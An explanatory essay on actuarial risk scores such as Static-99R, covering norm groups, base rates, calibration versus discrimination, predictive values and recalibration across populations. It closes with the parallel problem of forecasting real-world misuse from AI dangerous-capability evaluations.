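# Forecasting real-world misuse from risk scores and evaluations built on other populations

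## Risk scores, norm groups and the outcomes they predict

A risk score is a number, computed by a fixed rule from known features of a case, that people use to predict a later harmful outcome. Doctors use such scores for heart attacks, and lenders use them for unpaid loans. The scores that people have argued about longest predict whether someone who has committed a crime will offend again. *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that police, probation officers, psychologists and psychiatrists in at least 44 countries assess that risk with structured tools. The results go to courts and review boards that decide on treatment and release. AI developers now face a related problem, because they test a model on particular tasks or people under controlled conditions and then have to judge what other people will do with it elsewhere.

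Structured tools spread because unaided judgement did badly. In-Mind cites a 1981 report in which clinicians who predicted violence by mentally ill offenders after release were right about one time in three. Some of the tools that followed use structured professional judgement, which gives the professional a list of factors to consider but leaves the final rating to that person. Actuarial tools, the only ones that produce a risk score in the strict sense, fix the factors, the points for each factor and how the points are added up, and they attach an expected rate of reoffending to every total.

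### From case files to a table of rates

The developers of an actuarial score start with features that earlier research has linked to the outcome and that prisons and courts have routinely recorded. They assign points to each feature. Then they take a sample of people released years ago, score each person on the facts as they stood at release, and search later criminal records to see who offended again within a set period, such as five years. They publish a table showing the share of people at each score who reoffended.

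The table gives the score its meaning, because a score of 4 alone has no probability attached to it. The norm group is the sample of cases from which the developers calculated the table's percentiles or expected outcome rates. A base rate is the share of cases in a given population that have the outcome within a given period. Reoffending has no single base rate, because the rate depends on the population and the period.

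### Static-99R

The best documented example is Static-99R, a ten-item scale for men with a sexual offence on record. Karl Hanson, then at Canada's Solicitor General department, and David Thornton, then at the English prison service, created the original Static-99 in 1999 by merging two shorter instruments of their own. The "R" marks a 2009 revision with new points for age. *Static-99R*, a profile for American practitioners from the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, estimates that an evaluator can score the scale in 10 to 60 minutes without an interview. The scale is probably popular more for this convenience than for its accuracy. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders*, the technical report behind the revision, rates the original as not notably more accurate than its competitors.

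Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016) set out the points. Age at release counts for anything from 1 point (18 to 34) down to −3 (60 or older), and earlier sexual offences count for 0 to 3. The other eight items add one point each:

- never having lived with a lover for two years
- a conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the index offence, which is normally the most recent sexual offence
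- an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence
- four or more earlier sentencing dates
- any conviction for a sexual offence without contact, such as exhibitionism
- any victim outside the family
- any victim who was a stranger
- any male victim

A hypothetical man of 30 has one earlier conviction, for a sexual offence against a woman he did not know, and has never lived with a partner. He scores 5, with one point each for his age, the earlier offence, never having lived with a partner, an unrelated victim and a victim who was a stranger. If he left prison at 62 with the same record, he would score 1.

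The rules restrict the scale to adult men with a charge or conviction for a sexual offence against a child or a non-consenting adult. They exclude women, nearly all adolescents, and men whose only offence is possessing or distributing child pornography. Evaluators must follow the instructions even where doing so feels silly, because every departure makes the man's score less comparable with those of the norm group.

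To revise the scale, the developers gathered 24 existing datasets, 11 from Canada, 6 from the United States and the rest from Europe and New Zealand. These covered 8,390 men who had left custody or begun supervision between 1957 and 2007. Many of the datasets sampled unusual groups, such as men in intensive treatment, men under evaluation for civil commitment (detention after the end of a sentence because of future danger) and, in one German sample, perpetrators of sexual homicide. The current table of rates in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators’ Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses 12 "routine" samples, which approximate everyone in a correctional system with a sexual offence. Three are Canadian, five are American, and the others come from London, Berlin, Sweden and Austria. Of the 7,244 men in these samples with a full five years of follow-up, 483 reoffended, a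 base rate of 6.7%.

| Score | Men followed for 5 years | Reoffended | Observed rate | Expected rate, 5 years | Expected rate, 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 119 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 848 | 18 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1,155 | 35 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 965 | 74 | 7.7% | 9.2% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 332 | 61 | 18.4% | 17.6% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 112 | 36 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 40.9% |
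| 10 | 12 | 6 | 50.0% | 48.7% | not given |

The expected rates differ from the observed ones because the developers do not publish the raw counts as predictions. The counts are too ragged for that. None of the 119 men with a score of −3 reoffended, but their risk is surely not zero, and the figure for a score of 10 rests on 12 people. Men who scored 1 even reoffended slightly more often than men who scored 2. So the developers fit a smooth curve by logistic regression, a method in which each extra point multiplies the odds of the outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by a constant factor. With p for the probability of reoffending within five years, the published rates follow this equation almost exactly:

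log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.04 + 0.373 × (score − 2)

The slope, 0.373, means that the odds rise by about 45% with each point. The constant, −3.04, sets the rate for a man in the middle of the range, at a score of 2. Another population could have the same slope but a different constant. Higher scores would still indicate higher risk in that population, but every probability in the table would be wrong for it.

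The workbook contains a second table for that reason. It is based on 860 men whom authorities had already identified as high in risk and need, for instance by holding them to the last day of their sentence. Within five years, 19.1% of them reoffended. The expected reoffending rate for a score of 2 is 11.3% in that table and 4.6% in the routine one. Helmus and colleagues consider the routine table the right one for most situations.

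Percentiles are based on another norm group, four Canadian samples with 2,011 men in all. A score of 6 puts a man at about the 94th percentile of that group. His expected five-year reoffending rate is 17.6%, though the percentile could easily be mistaken for his likelihood of reoffending.

### What counts as reoffending

For Static-99R, the outcome is a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence. Roughly half of the samples behind the norms had no data on charges and relied on convictions alone, according to Public Safety Canada. Two Californian samples, added to the norm group later, counted arrests. All of these measures underestimate the true rate of sexual reoffending, because victims often do not report offences and cases collapse. After a plea bargain, a sexual assault may also be recorded as an ordinary assault. Only 6 of the 24 datasets in *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders*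 came from researchers who had tried to find such cases, with uncertain success.

A rate of 4.6% therefore means that about 5 men in 100 will turn up in the records again. More will reoffend, but nobody knows how many. If the police are equally likely to catch high and low scorers who reoffend, the undercount lowers all the rates without changing their ranking. But if the police watch high scorers more closely, that extra scrutiny accounts for some of the score's apparent success.

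The expected rate also depends on the length of the follow-up. For a score of 2, it rises from 4.6% at five years to 7.2% at ten and 8.9% at twenty. The twenty-year figure is a statistical projection from the shorter periods rather than counted directly.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are two separate measures of how well a risk score performs. Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases that will have the outcome above cases that will not. Calibration is how closely the outcome rates it predicts match the rates later observed.

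The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher score than a random case without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Static-99R averages about 0.70, so a randomly chosen man who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not about 70% of the time. Its developers call this moderate accuracy, which seems fair.

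One common check of calibration divides the number of outcomes that the table predicts by the number that occurred, so a ratio of 1 means that the totals agree. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences implied by Static-99R*, a summary of the study behind the current norms, recommends this ratio for testing the scale on new samples. The ratio is not exactly 1 even for the men whose data produced the table. Multiplying each expected five-year rate by the number of men with that score gives about 515 reoffenders for scores up to 10, while the records contain 481, a ratio of 1.07. The totals differ because the developers estimated a curve within each sample and then averaged the curves, instead of pooling all the men.

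A score can do well on one of the two properties and badly on the other, as ten invented cases show. Suppose a prison service builds a score from 1 to 10 on a norm group in which half the men reoffended. Its table gives an expected reoffending rate of 5% for a score of 1, 15% for a score of 2, and so on in steps of ten percentage points up to 95% for a score of 10. Another prison adopts the score and releases ten men, one with each score. Only the men with scores of 9 and 10 reoffend.

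| Scores | Expected rates | Expected number who reoffend | Number who did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 45%, 55%, 65%, 75% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 9, 10 | 85%, 95% | 1.8 | 2 |
| All ten | | 5.0 | 2 |

Two of the ten men reoffended, so there are 16 ways to pair a man who reoffended with one who did not. The reoffender has the higher score in all 16, which makes the AUC 1. Yet the table predicted five reoffenders. A parole board that held back everyone with an expected rate above 50% would have kept five men in prison, three of whom would not have reoffended. The AUC cannot detect this error, because multiplying every rate by 0.4 would correct the expected total to two without changing the order of the men or the AUC. Conversely, if all ten men had a rate of 20%, the expected total would be right, but the score would not distinguish between them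 and the AUC would be 0.5.

The original Static-99 gave one point to men under 25 and otherwise ignored age. Because offending falls steeply in later life, its table overstated the risk that older men would reoffend. New age points improved the AUC only slightly, but *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* reports that the expected rates for older men then fitted much better. Judged by the AUC alone, the revision would have seemed barely worthwhile.

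Whether a risk score needs to provide a ranking or a probability depends on the decision. A probation service with 50 treatment places and 200 candidates needs a ranking. A court that may detain a man only if he is "more likely than not" to reoffend needs a probability, which depends more heavily than a ranking on who was in the norm group.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, tasks that could cause serious harm. In biology, one of the main domains, testers ask a model to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work of a kind that a weapon maker would also need, and some run trials that compare people working with and without the model. In cyber security, another main domain, they give the model access to a practice network and record whether it finds a flaw and breaks in. AI companies and government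 bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute run these tests, and several companies have said in advance that they will apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. These organisations treat a strong result as a warning about misuse because whatever a model does for a tester it may also do for a threat actor, a person or group that tries to cause the harm, and if they waited for an attack, the harm would already have happened. But nobody has followed a large sample of models forward from their test results and counted the attacks, so there is no equivalent of the Static-99R table for converting a result into an expected rate. Developers can rank their models by capability without such a table, but they need some estimate of the absolute risk to decide that a particular model is safe enough to release.

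Three questions remain. When a score is used on people outside its norm group, does it still rank them correctly, and do its expected rates still hold? How does its accuracy change when the outcome is rare, or when an expert overrides the risk level it gives? Can evaluations of AI models, run on particular subjects in particular conditions, forecast how other people will misuse those models in other settings?

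## Base rates and the meaning of a high score

A test can rank people better than chance and still produce more wrong predictions than a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this argument about the psychological tests that clinics then used to classify patients and forecast how they would fare. If 90% of a clinic's patients are not psychotic, a psychologist who writes "not psychotic" for every patient will be right 90% of the time. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They added that researchers rarely reported base rates, so most published tests could not be checked against this standard.

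The argument concerns yes-or-no verdicts, so somebody first has to choose a cut-off and label every score at or above it "high risk". Two figures then describe the test. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags as well. (Many papers give the specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

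Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, restated the case with a test that detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a setting where 10% of patients are psychotic. Among 1,000 patients, the test misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and flags 135 of the 900 who are not. That is 150 mistakes, compared with 100 if every patient were classified as not psychotic. Yet the test is good by the usual measure. Treated as a two-valued score, it has an AUC of 0.85, far above the figure of about 0.70 for Static-99R.

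The general condition takes a few lines of algebra. Write P for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. The test's share of mistakes is P(1 − s) + (1 − P)f, the missed cases plus the false alarms. A rule that always predicts "no" is wrong only about the people who have the outcome, so its share of mistakes is P. The test does better only if

P > f / (s + f)

For the test above, that means a base rate over 15%. Once the base rate passes 85%, the test is no better than always predicting "yes".

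Improving a test's ability to find true cases can lead to more errors overall. In another of Meehl's examples, a revised index finds an extra 20 of every 100 schizophrenic patients and wrongly flags an extra 5 of every 100 others. In a clinic where a tenth of the patients are schizophrenic, the revision adds 20 correct diagnoses and 45 false ones per 1,000 patients. His extreme case was an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people over eight years without a suicide, so any test-based warning of suicide there would have been a false alarm.

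### Predictive values from Bayes' rule

Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the test flagged. A parole board sees the flag and wants to know how many people with that flag will reoffend. That share is called the positive predictive value. The two are easy to confuse, and Meehl and Rosen had noticed their own colleagues doing so, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later experimental study of the mistake.

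Bayes' rule converts one into the other. In any population, a share Ps of all the people have the outcome and a flag, while a share (1 − P)f have the flag without the outcome. The positive predictive value is the first group divided by both together:

positive predictive value = Ps / (Ps + (1 − P)f)

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who do not go on to have the outcome, follows in the same way:

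negative predictive value = (1 − P)(1 − f) / ((1 − P)(1 − f) + P(1 − s))

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, which gives it an AUC of 0.70, and we apply it to 10,000 people in each of three populations.

| Base rate | Flagged, with the outcome | Flagged, without it | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2,100 of 3,000 | 2,100 of 7,000 | 50% | 84.5% |
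| 5% | 350 of 500 | 2,850 of 9,500 | 10.9% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 2,997 of 9,990 | 0.2% | 99.96% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by s/f, which is 2.33 in each row. This raises a person's probability of the outcome from 30% to 50% in the first population, but only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 429 in the last. A person labeled "high risk" in the last population therefore still has a 99.8% chance of not having the outcome.

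The negative predictive values rise mostly because the base rate falls. At a base rate of 0.1%, a rule that always predicts "no" is right 99.9% of the time. That rule makes 3,000, 500 and 10 mistakes in the three rows, while the test makes 3,000 in each.

Even very accurate tests have the same problem when the outcome is rare enough. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, an introduction to Bayes' rule for clinicians, uses the example of a hypothetical disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 999 who are not, so a person who tests positive has a 9% chance of being ill.

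With outcomes this rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) uses the "number needed to detain", which is the number of flagged people a hospital would have to hold to prevent one of them from being violent. It equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value. For the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an actuarial scale, one validation study found a sensitivity of 73% and a false positive rate of 37%. Where 3.6% of patients commit a serious assault, the number needed to detain is 15, and raising the sensitivity by a fifth reduces it only to 13. Buchanan concluded that even substantially better instruments might change little. That is too pessimistic about reducing false positives, because halving their rate would cut the number to about 8. But a developer can usually reduce false positives only by raising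 the cut-off, which lowers the sensitivity.

### Four instruments at recent base rates

*The key role of base rates* (2025), a systematic review in Swiss Medical Weekly, applied this arithmetic to four widely used instruments: Static-99R for sexual offences, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) for violent offences, the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) for violence against a partner, and the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) for offending of any kind. The reviewers screened 644 records and kept 102 studies. The four instruments had similar median AUCs, between 0.68 and 0.71.

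The pooled estimates of sensitivity and false positive rate used only 24 of the studies, covering 23,398 people. Most of the others reported an AUC without the counts needed to calculate a predictive value. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, by Singh, Fazel and colleagues, had collected results for 13,045 people and found the same gap, with validation studies often omitting how many of the people rated high risk had become violent. Meehl and Rosen's 1955 complaint still applies to much of this literature.

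The Swiss reviewers then searched official statistics and published research for recent reoffending rates, and calculated predictive values at the lowest and highest rates they found for each type of offence.

| Instrument | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Base rate, lowest and highest | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static-99R (sexual) | 46% | 14% | 2%, 13% | 6.4%, 33.4% | 98.7%, 91.5% |
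| VRAG (violent) | 62% | 30% | 13%, 21% | 23.4%, 35.2% | 92.4%, 87.3% |
| ODARA (partner) | 82% | 39% | 13%, 46% | 23.6%, 63.8% | 93.3%, 79.4% |
| LSI-R (general) | 64% | 43% | 27%, 53% | 35.5%, 62.6% | 81.0%, 58.3% |

At the low base rate, about 15 of every 16 men whom Static-99R flags would have no new conviction for a sexual offence. At the 6.7% base rate of the scale's routine norm samples, the same sensitivity and false positive rate give a positive predictive value of about 19%.

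These figures are rough. The Static-99R row pools seven samples. Four used a cut-off of 4, one used a cut-off of 6, and two did not report theirs. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 69%, and the 6.4% figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because it follows from the arithmetic.

*The key role of base rates* concludes that evaluators should rely mainly on percentile ranks and treat expected reoffending rates with caution. This advice is sound but limited. A man at the 94th percentile of a norm group stays there whether one in six men with his score reoffend or one in sixty, so a change in the base rate doesn't make his percentile rank wrong. For the same reason, the rank doesn't help a court that needs a probability. The review also recommends that evaluators report the positive predictive value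 and explain what it means for the case at hand. That requires a base rate, so they must either find a local one or recalibrate the published table (adjust its rates to fit the new population while keeping the score).

An older review, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), based its predictive values on more samples and reported a higher figure for violent offending. It combined 73 samples from 13 countries with 24,847 people, 23.7% of whom offended over an average of about four years. It covered nine instruments and excluded the samples used to develop the actuarial ones, because those may make a tool look more accurate than it is. Of the people whom the violence tools classed as at risk, a median of 41% went on to offend violently, and 91% of those classed as low risk did not. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment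 tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, a summary for clinicians, gives the corresponding positive predictive values as 23% for sexual offending and 52% for any offending.

The summary calls the 41% no better than chance, which seems to mean a coin toss. The median base rate of violence in these samples was 32%, so about 32% of people flagged at random would have offended. The tools did only modestly better because Fazel and colleagues counted both moderate and high ratings as "at risk". As a result, the violence tools caught 92% of the people who offended but also flagged 64% of those who did not. At a base rate of 32%, such a tool misclassifies about 46% of people, while predicting that nobody will offend misclassifies about 32%, so the tool fails Meehl and Rosen's standard.

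The tool is still informative about the people it doesn't flag, roughly a quarter of the total. Their chance of violence is about 9%, far below the overall rate of 32%, whereas a flag raises the chance only to 41%. Fazel and colleagues therefore rated the tools as good at identifying low-risk people and moderately good for guiding treatment, but found no support for detaining people on the basis of the tools alone.

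### Why a base rate does not stay put

The VRAG's developers built it on a sample in which 31% reoffended violently. At that base rate, its positive predictive value would be 48%, about double the 23% at the lowest recent rate. Reoffending has fallen in many countries over recent decades, and *The key role of base rates* lists treatment programmes and an ageing prison population among the influences. An evaluator who quotes an old table will therefore tend to overstate the risk.

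Time is only part of the difference. The VRAG's original sample consisted of Canadian prisoners and psychiatric inpatients, while the recent rates come from general groups of offenders in Austria, followed for four years, and Germany, followed for six. The two rates for sexual offences are even less comparable. The 2% is a German national figure for new convictions within three years, while the 13% comes from a five-year follow-up of Australian offenders with mental disorders whom clinicians had already judged to be at high risk. The rates for partner violence, 13% in Germany and 46% in Australia, are more comparable because both count new police registrations within one year.

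The base rate also depends on how the outcome is defined. Buchanan cites an American survey in which 17% of respondents reported some violence in the previous year, and a trial in which 3.6% of patients with schizophrenia used a weapon or caused serious injury within six months. If the VRAG's sensitivity and false positive rate are held fixed, the number needed to detain rises from 3.5 at the first base rate to 15 at the second. An agency that cares only about the gravest acts, as most people would say it should, therefore has a harder prediction problem because those acts are rarer.

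### Offences that nobody records

The undercount in criminal records does more than shrink the base rates, because it distorts the two predictive values in opposite directions.

Suppose that 15% of 10,000 released men reoffend and the police catch one in three reoffenders, regardless of score. The records show a base rate of 5%. A score with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true false positive rate of 30% flags 3,600 men, of whom 1,050 reoffend, so its positive predictive value is 29%. Researchers who work from the records find only 350 of these reoffenders and report a positive predictive value of about 10%. They count the other 3,250 flagged men as false alarms, although 700 of them did reoffend. Among the 6,400 unflagged men, 450 reoffend and the records show 150. The negative predictive value therefore appears to be 98% but is really 93%, so the records understate the risk among unflagged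 men as well as flagged men.

Uneven policing can make a worthless score look useful. Imagine that high and low scorers both reoffend at a rate of 15%, but close supervision exposes 40% of high-scoring reoffenders while ordinary policing exposes only 20% of low-scoring ones. The recorded rates will be 6% and 3%, so high scorers will appear twice as likely to reoffend.

The norms for a risk score reflect how often offences are detected as well as how often they are committed. A table from a region where the police solve half of all sexual offences will predict twice as many reoffenders as the records show in a region where they solve a quarter, even if the men in both places behave identically. Official figures alone cannot show how much of the gap between Germany and Australia comes from differences in violence and how much from differences in reporting and police practice. A fall in recorded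 reoffending could also reflect either less offending or changes in reporting and policing. AI companies will face a similar problem because they can count only the misuse they notice.

Researchers can shrink the gap by looking beyond convictions. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which Buchanan describes, followed 1,136 patients after they left hospital and combined repeated interviews with information from other sources. Fazel and colleagues counted incidents from clinical records even when no conviction followed. This is probably one reason their base rate for violence, and with it their positive predictive value, is higher than in the Swiss review. Such methods are expensive and still miss whatever patients and witnesses conceal.

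### What a low predictive value leaves usable

Some critics conclude from figures like these that we should give up on prediction. Bokhari (2023), in *Clinical (In)Efficiency in the Prediction of Dangerous Behavior*, concludes that neither clinical judgement nor actuarial scales are anywhere near accurate enough for routine use. Bokhari is considering decisions about preventive detention, commitment to a secure hospital, parole and, in Texas, whether an execution may proceed. The conclusion is persuasive for decisions this serious. With a base rate of 5% and the 70/30 test from the worked example, a state would have to lock up nine people to stop one of them from reoffending. No court should accept that based on a score. Undetected offences don't justify it either, because nobody can show which of the other eight committed them.

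A score with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. Suppose a probation service can pay for 3,200 extra home visits among the 10,000 people in that example. If it chooses people at random, it will visit 160 of the 500 who are going to reoffend. If it visits the 3,200 whom the test flags, it will reach 350. The positive predictive value is 10.9%, so nearly nine in ten visits go to people who would not have reoffended anyway, but the service reaches more than twice as many of the people who would have, for the same money.

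Meehl's inequality treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, an assumption that Meehl acknowledges in a footnote may fail for prognoses. The harm of a false alarm depends on the action taken. A wasted visit takes an hour or two and a wrongful detention lasts years, so a predictive value high enough to justify a visit can be too low to justify detention. Some precautions also benefit people who were wrongly flagged. Buchanan points out that clinicians can treat drug use, which is strongly associated with violence, whatever the causal link turns out to be. A patient who would never have hurt anyone still benefits from being free of an addiction.

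This defence gets weaker as the outcome gets rarer. Among 10,000 people at a base rate of 0.1%, the flagged group contains 7 of the 10 who will have the outcome, against 3 in a random group of the same size, and the service makes about 429 visits for each of those 7. Only a very cheap precaution or a very grave harm would justify that. The precaution also has to work, and neither the AUC nor the predictive values show whether a home visit prevents anything.

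A "high risk" label assigned for a home visit also poses a practical danger, because it stays in the file, where a parole board may later find it. *The key role of base rates* cites research finding that mock jurors and professional judges both tend to overestimate risk even when they are given the specific reoffending rates. Evaluators should therefore at least write "11 in 100" beside "high risk", though this may not be enough to prevent the error.

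## What happens to a score in a new population

The Swiss reviewers calculated predictive values at different base rates while keeping each instrument's sensitivity and false positive rate fixed. Populations sometimes differ only in how common the outcome is, but they can also differ in their mix of cases, as when one prison holds older men than another, or in how strongly the features on the scoring sheet are linked to reoffending. These differences make a score less reliable in different ways, and users can correct for only some of them without building a new score.

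### A new base rate, a new mix or a new link

Suppose that reoffending becomes rarer, but reoffenders still have the same spread of scores as reoffenders had before, and so do the men who stay out of trouble. The AUC depends only on those two spreads, so it stays the same. The expected rates are now too high, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error:

odds of reoffending at a given score = odds in the whole population × (share of reoffenders with that score / share of non-reoffenders with that score)

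The ratio in brackets has not changed, so the odds at every score fall by the same factor as the odds in the whole population. In a table built by logistic regression, the correction adds a single constant to the log-odds. If the base rate in Static-99R's routine samples were 3.35% instead of 6.7%, the odds at every score would be 0.48 times as high. The expected five-year rate would fall from 4.6% to 2.3% for a score of 2, and from 17.6% to 9.3% for a score of 6.

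A change in the mix of cases has the opposite effect, changing the AUC but not the calibration. Suppose the routine Static-99R table is exactly right in two prisons. One releases 1,000 men with a score of 0 and 1,000 with a score of 8, and the other releases 1,000 men with a score of 3 and 1,000 with a score of 5. The AUC is 0.76 in the first prison and 0.59 in the second. It is lower in the second because the men there are closer together in risk. The table needs no recalibration, and recalibrating it would not raise the AUC.

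A difference in the mix of people sampled can look like a difference between countries. Earlier studies of Risk Matrix 2000, another scale for sexual offenders, found that its accuracy in ranking men differed between the United Kingdom and elsewhere. But the scale performed similarly in four routine samples from England and Wales, Scotland, Germany and Canada. *Assessment of Relative Risk for Sexual and Violent Recidivism* suggests that the earlier gap may have come from the type of sample and had little to do with the country.

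The link between the features and the outcome can change too. If each point on a scale adds less risk than it used to, the men stay in the right order, although the AUC falls, and users can correct the table by reducing the weight of a point. If some features stop predicting while others predict more strongly, the problem is worse because the order itself is wrong. Recalibration cannot fix this, because it gives the same new rate to everyone with the same total, even if their risks now differ. Something like this seems to have happened with the VRAG-R, a 2013 revision of the VRAG, among hospital inpatients. It ranks released offenders about as well as other scales do, but neither of two inpatient studies found that it predicted who would be violent.

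A new population can change a model's AUC or make its predicted rates wrong, and which to expect depends partly on the direction of cause and effect, according to van Amsterdam (2024) in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. In diagnosis, the outcome causes the features. A heart clinic sees more heart attacks than a family doctor does, but a heart attack produces the same chest pain in both places, so the AUC should stay the same and the predicted rates should be wrong. In prognosis, the features come before the outcome. One clinic may have older patients than another, but two patients with the same age and cholesterol should face the same risk wherever they are treated, so the predicted rates should stay accurate and the AUC should change. Van Amsterdam checked this against 1,170 published validations of heart disease models and found, as predicted,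 that the AUC varied more for prognostic models. Only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, so the support is modest.

Predicting reoffending is a kind of prognosis, so on this account Static-99R's table of reoffending rates should hold in new populations and its AUC should vary. Nearly the reverse has happened, likely in part because many of the scale's items are signs of risk rather than causes. Having had a stranger as a victim does not make a man offend again, though it may reflect something about him that does. Van Amsterdam's example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, where smoking causes both. When two populations differ in the hidden cause, neither the ranking nor the rates can be relied on.

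### Which facts to measure again

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general approach to this problem, which they call transportability. A finding is transportable if researchers can work out what it would be in a new population from what they learned in the old one plus some limited new measurements. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every variable that may arise differently in the new population. They can carry over what they learned about how the unmarked variables arise, but they may have to measure the marked ones again.

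Suppose a trial in one city finds that a drug works better in younger patients, and doctors in a city with an older population want to know how well it would work there. If the cities differ only in age, the doctors can work this out without a second trial by averaging the effects measured at each age in the first city, weighted by the number of people of that age in the second. But if the cities also differ in something that alters the drug's effect and that nobody recorded, this calculation will give the wrong answer.

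A change in the mix of scores alone is the easiest to handle, because the new prison only has to score its men. If half score 3 and half score 5, the routine table implies that 9.65% will reoffend within five years, and the prison can calculate this without following them up. If only the base rate has changed, the prison needs the overall number of reoffenders but not their scores. If the link between score and reoffending has changed, the prison has to follow its own men for years and record who reoffended at each score.

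Data from the old population cannot show which of these situations applies. A variable without a mark in the diagram represents an assumption that the two populations are alike in some respect, and someone has to justify that assumption using outside knowledge. For reoffending that knowledge is limited, so in practice researchers have found out which situation applies by following men in one place after another.

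### Stable ranking and unstable rates

The developers of Static-99 analysed newer samples and found that these did not reproduce the sexual reoffending rates published in the original table. *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, a critical article in an American journal of psychiatry and law, reports their explanation that the old norms reflected reoffending in the 1970s and 1980s, and that sexual reoffending had since fallen in Canada and the United States. By then evaluators had been relying on the old percentages for almost a decade.

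The first large study of the problem was a meta-analysis by Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012), *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R*. Researchers had published a great deal on whether risk scales rank offenders correctly, but almost nothing on whether the reoffending rates attached to each score hold in new samples. The meta-analysis estimated the slope and constant of a logistic regression for each of 23 samples, which included 8,106 men in total. The scales ranked offenders about equally well across samples, but the reoffending rates for men with the same score varied widely, by much more than chance would explain.

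Lee and Hanson (2021), in *Updated 5-Year and New 10-Year Sexual Recidivism Rate Norms for Static-99R*, repeated the exercise on the 12 routine samples behind the current table (7,224 men according to the abstract, 7,244 according to the evaluators' workbook). The slopes varied no more than chance would produce, but the constants still differed significantly, even though none of the samples was preselected for high risk. A man with a score of 6 is therefore riskier than a man with a score of 2 by a similar factor in each sample, but the risk for a score of 2 depends on the sample.

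The finding about the slopes is a little weaker than it sounds. The 12 samples average only about 40 reoffenders each, so a moderate difference in slope between two countries could easily be mistaken for chance.

Nobody has fully explained why the rates vary. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, reports that the obvious candidates (the year of release, the type of offence, whether researchers counted charges or convictions) accounted for little of the variation in an earlier analysis. The scale's developers think the more likely explanation is that samples differ in risk factors the scale does not measure, mainly dynamic ones. These are problems that can change over time, such as impulsiveness or trouble keeping a stable relationship. Static-99R consists almost entirely of facts about the past, so two groups with identical scores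 can differ greatly in their dynamic factors.

Some support for this comes from samples that authorities had already selected as dangerous. In *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?*, Hanson, Thornton and colleagues (2016) compared routine, treatment and preselected high-risk groups, using 21 samples that totaled 8,805 men. The high-risk men reoffended more often than routine men with the same score, at least in the low and middle range. The evidence that treatment samples form a separate group was weak, and they recommended against giving those samples their own table.

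### Recalibrating from one norm group to another

If the slope is the same everywhere, one known rate in a new population should be enough to correct the whole table. The 2016 norms allow a test of this because they contain separate tables for routine and preselected high-risk samples. Suppose an evaluator has the whole routine table but knows the high-risk rate only for a score of 2.

In routine samples, 5.6% of men with a score of 2 were expected to reoffend within five years, which is odds of 0.0593. In high-risk samples the figure was 11.3%, or odds of 0.1274. The second odds are 2.15 times the first, and multiplying the odds by 2.15 is the same as adding 0.76 to the log-odds. The evaluator now applies that shift to a score of 6. The routine rate there was 20.5%, or odds of 0.258, so

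0.258 × 2.15 = 0.555, and 0.555 / (1 + 0.555) = 36%

The high-risk table gives 25.7% for a score of 6. The evaluator has overstated the man's risk by 10 percentage points, and the unadjusted routine figure would have been closer.

The current norms show the same pattern across the whole range. The figures in the routine column come from the 2021 update, while those in the high-risk column still date from 2016.

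| Score | Routine samples, 5 years | High-risk samples, 5 years | High-risk odds divided by routine odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.6% | 5.6% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.7% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 48.7% | 48.4% | 1.0 |

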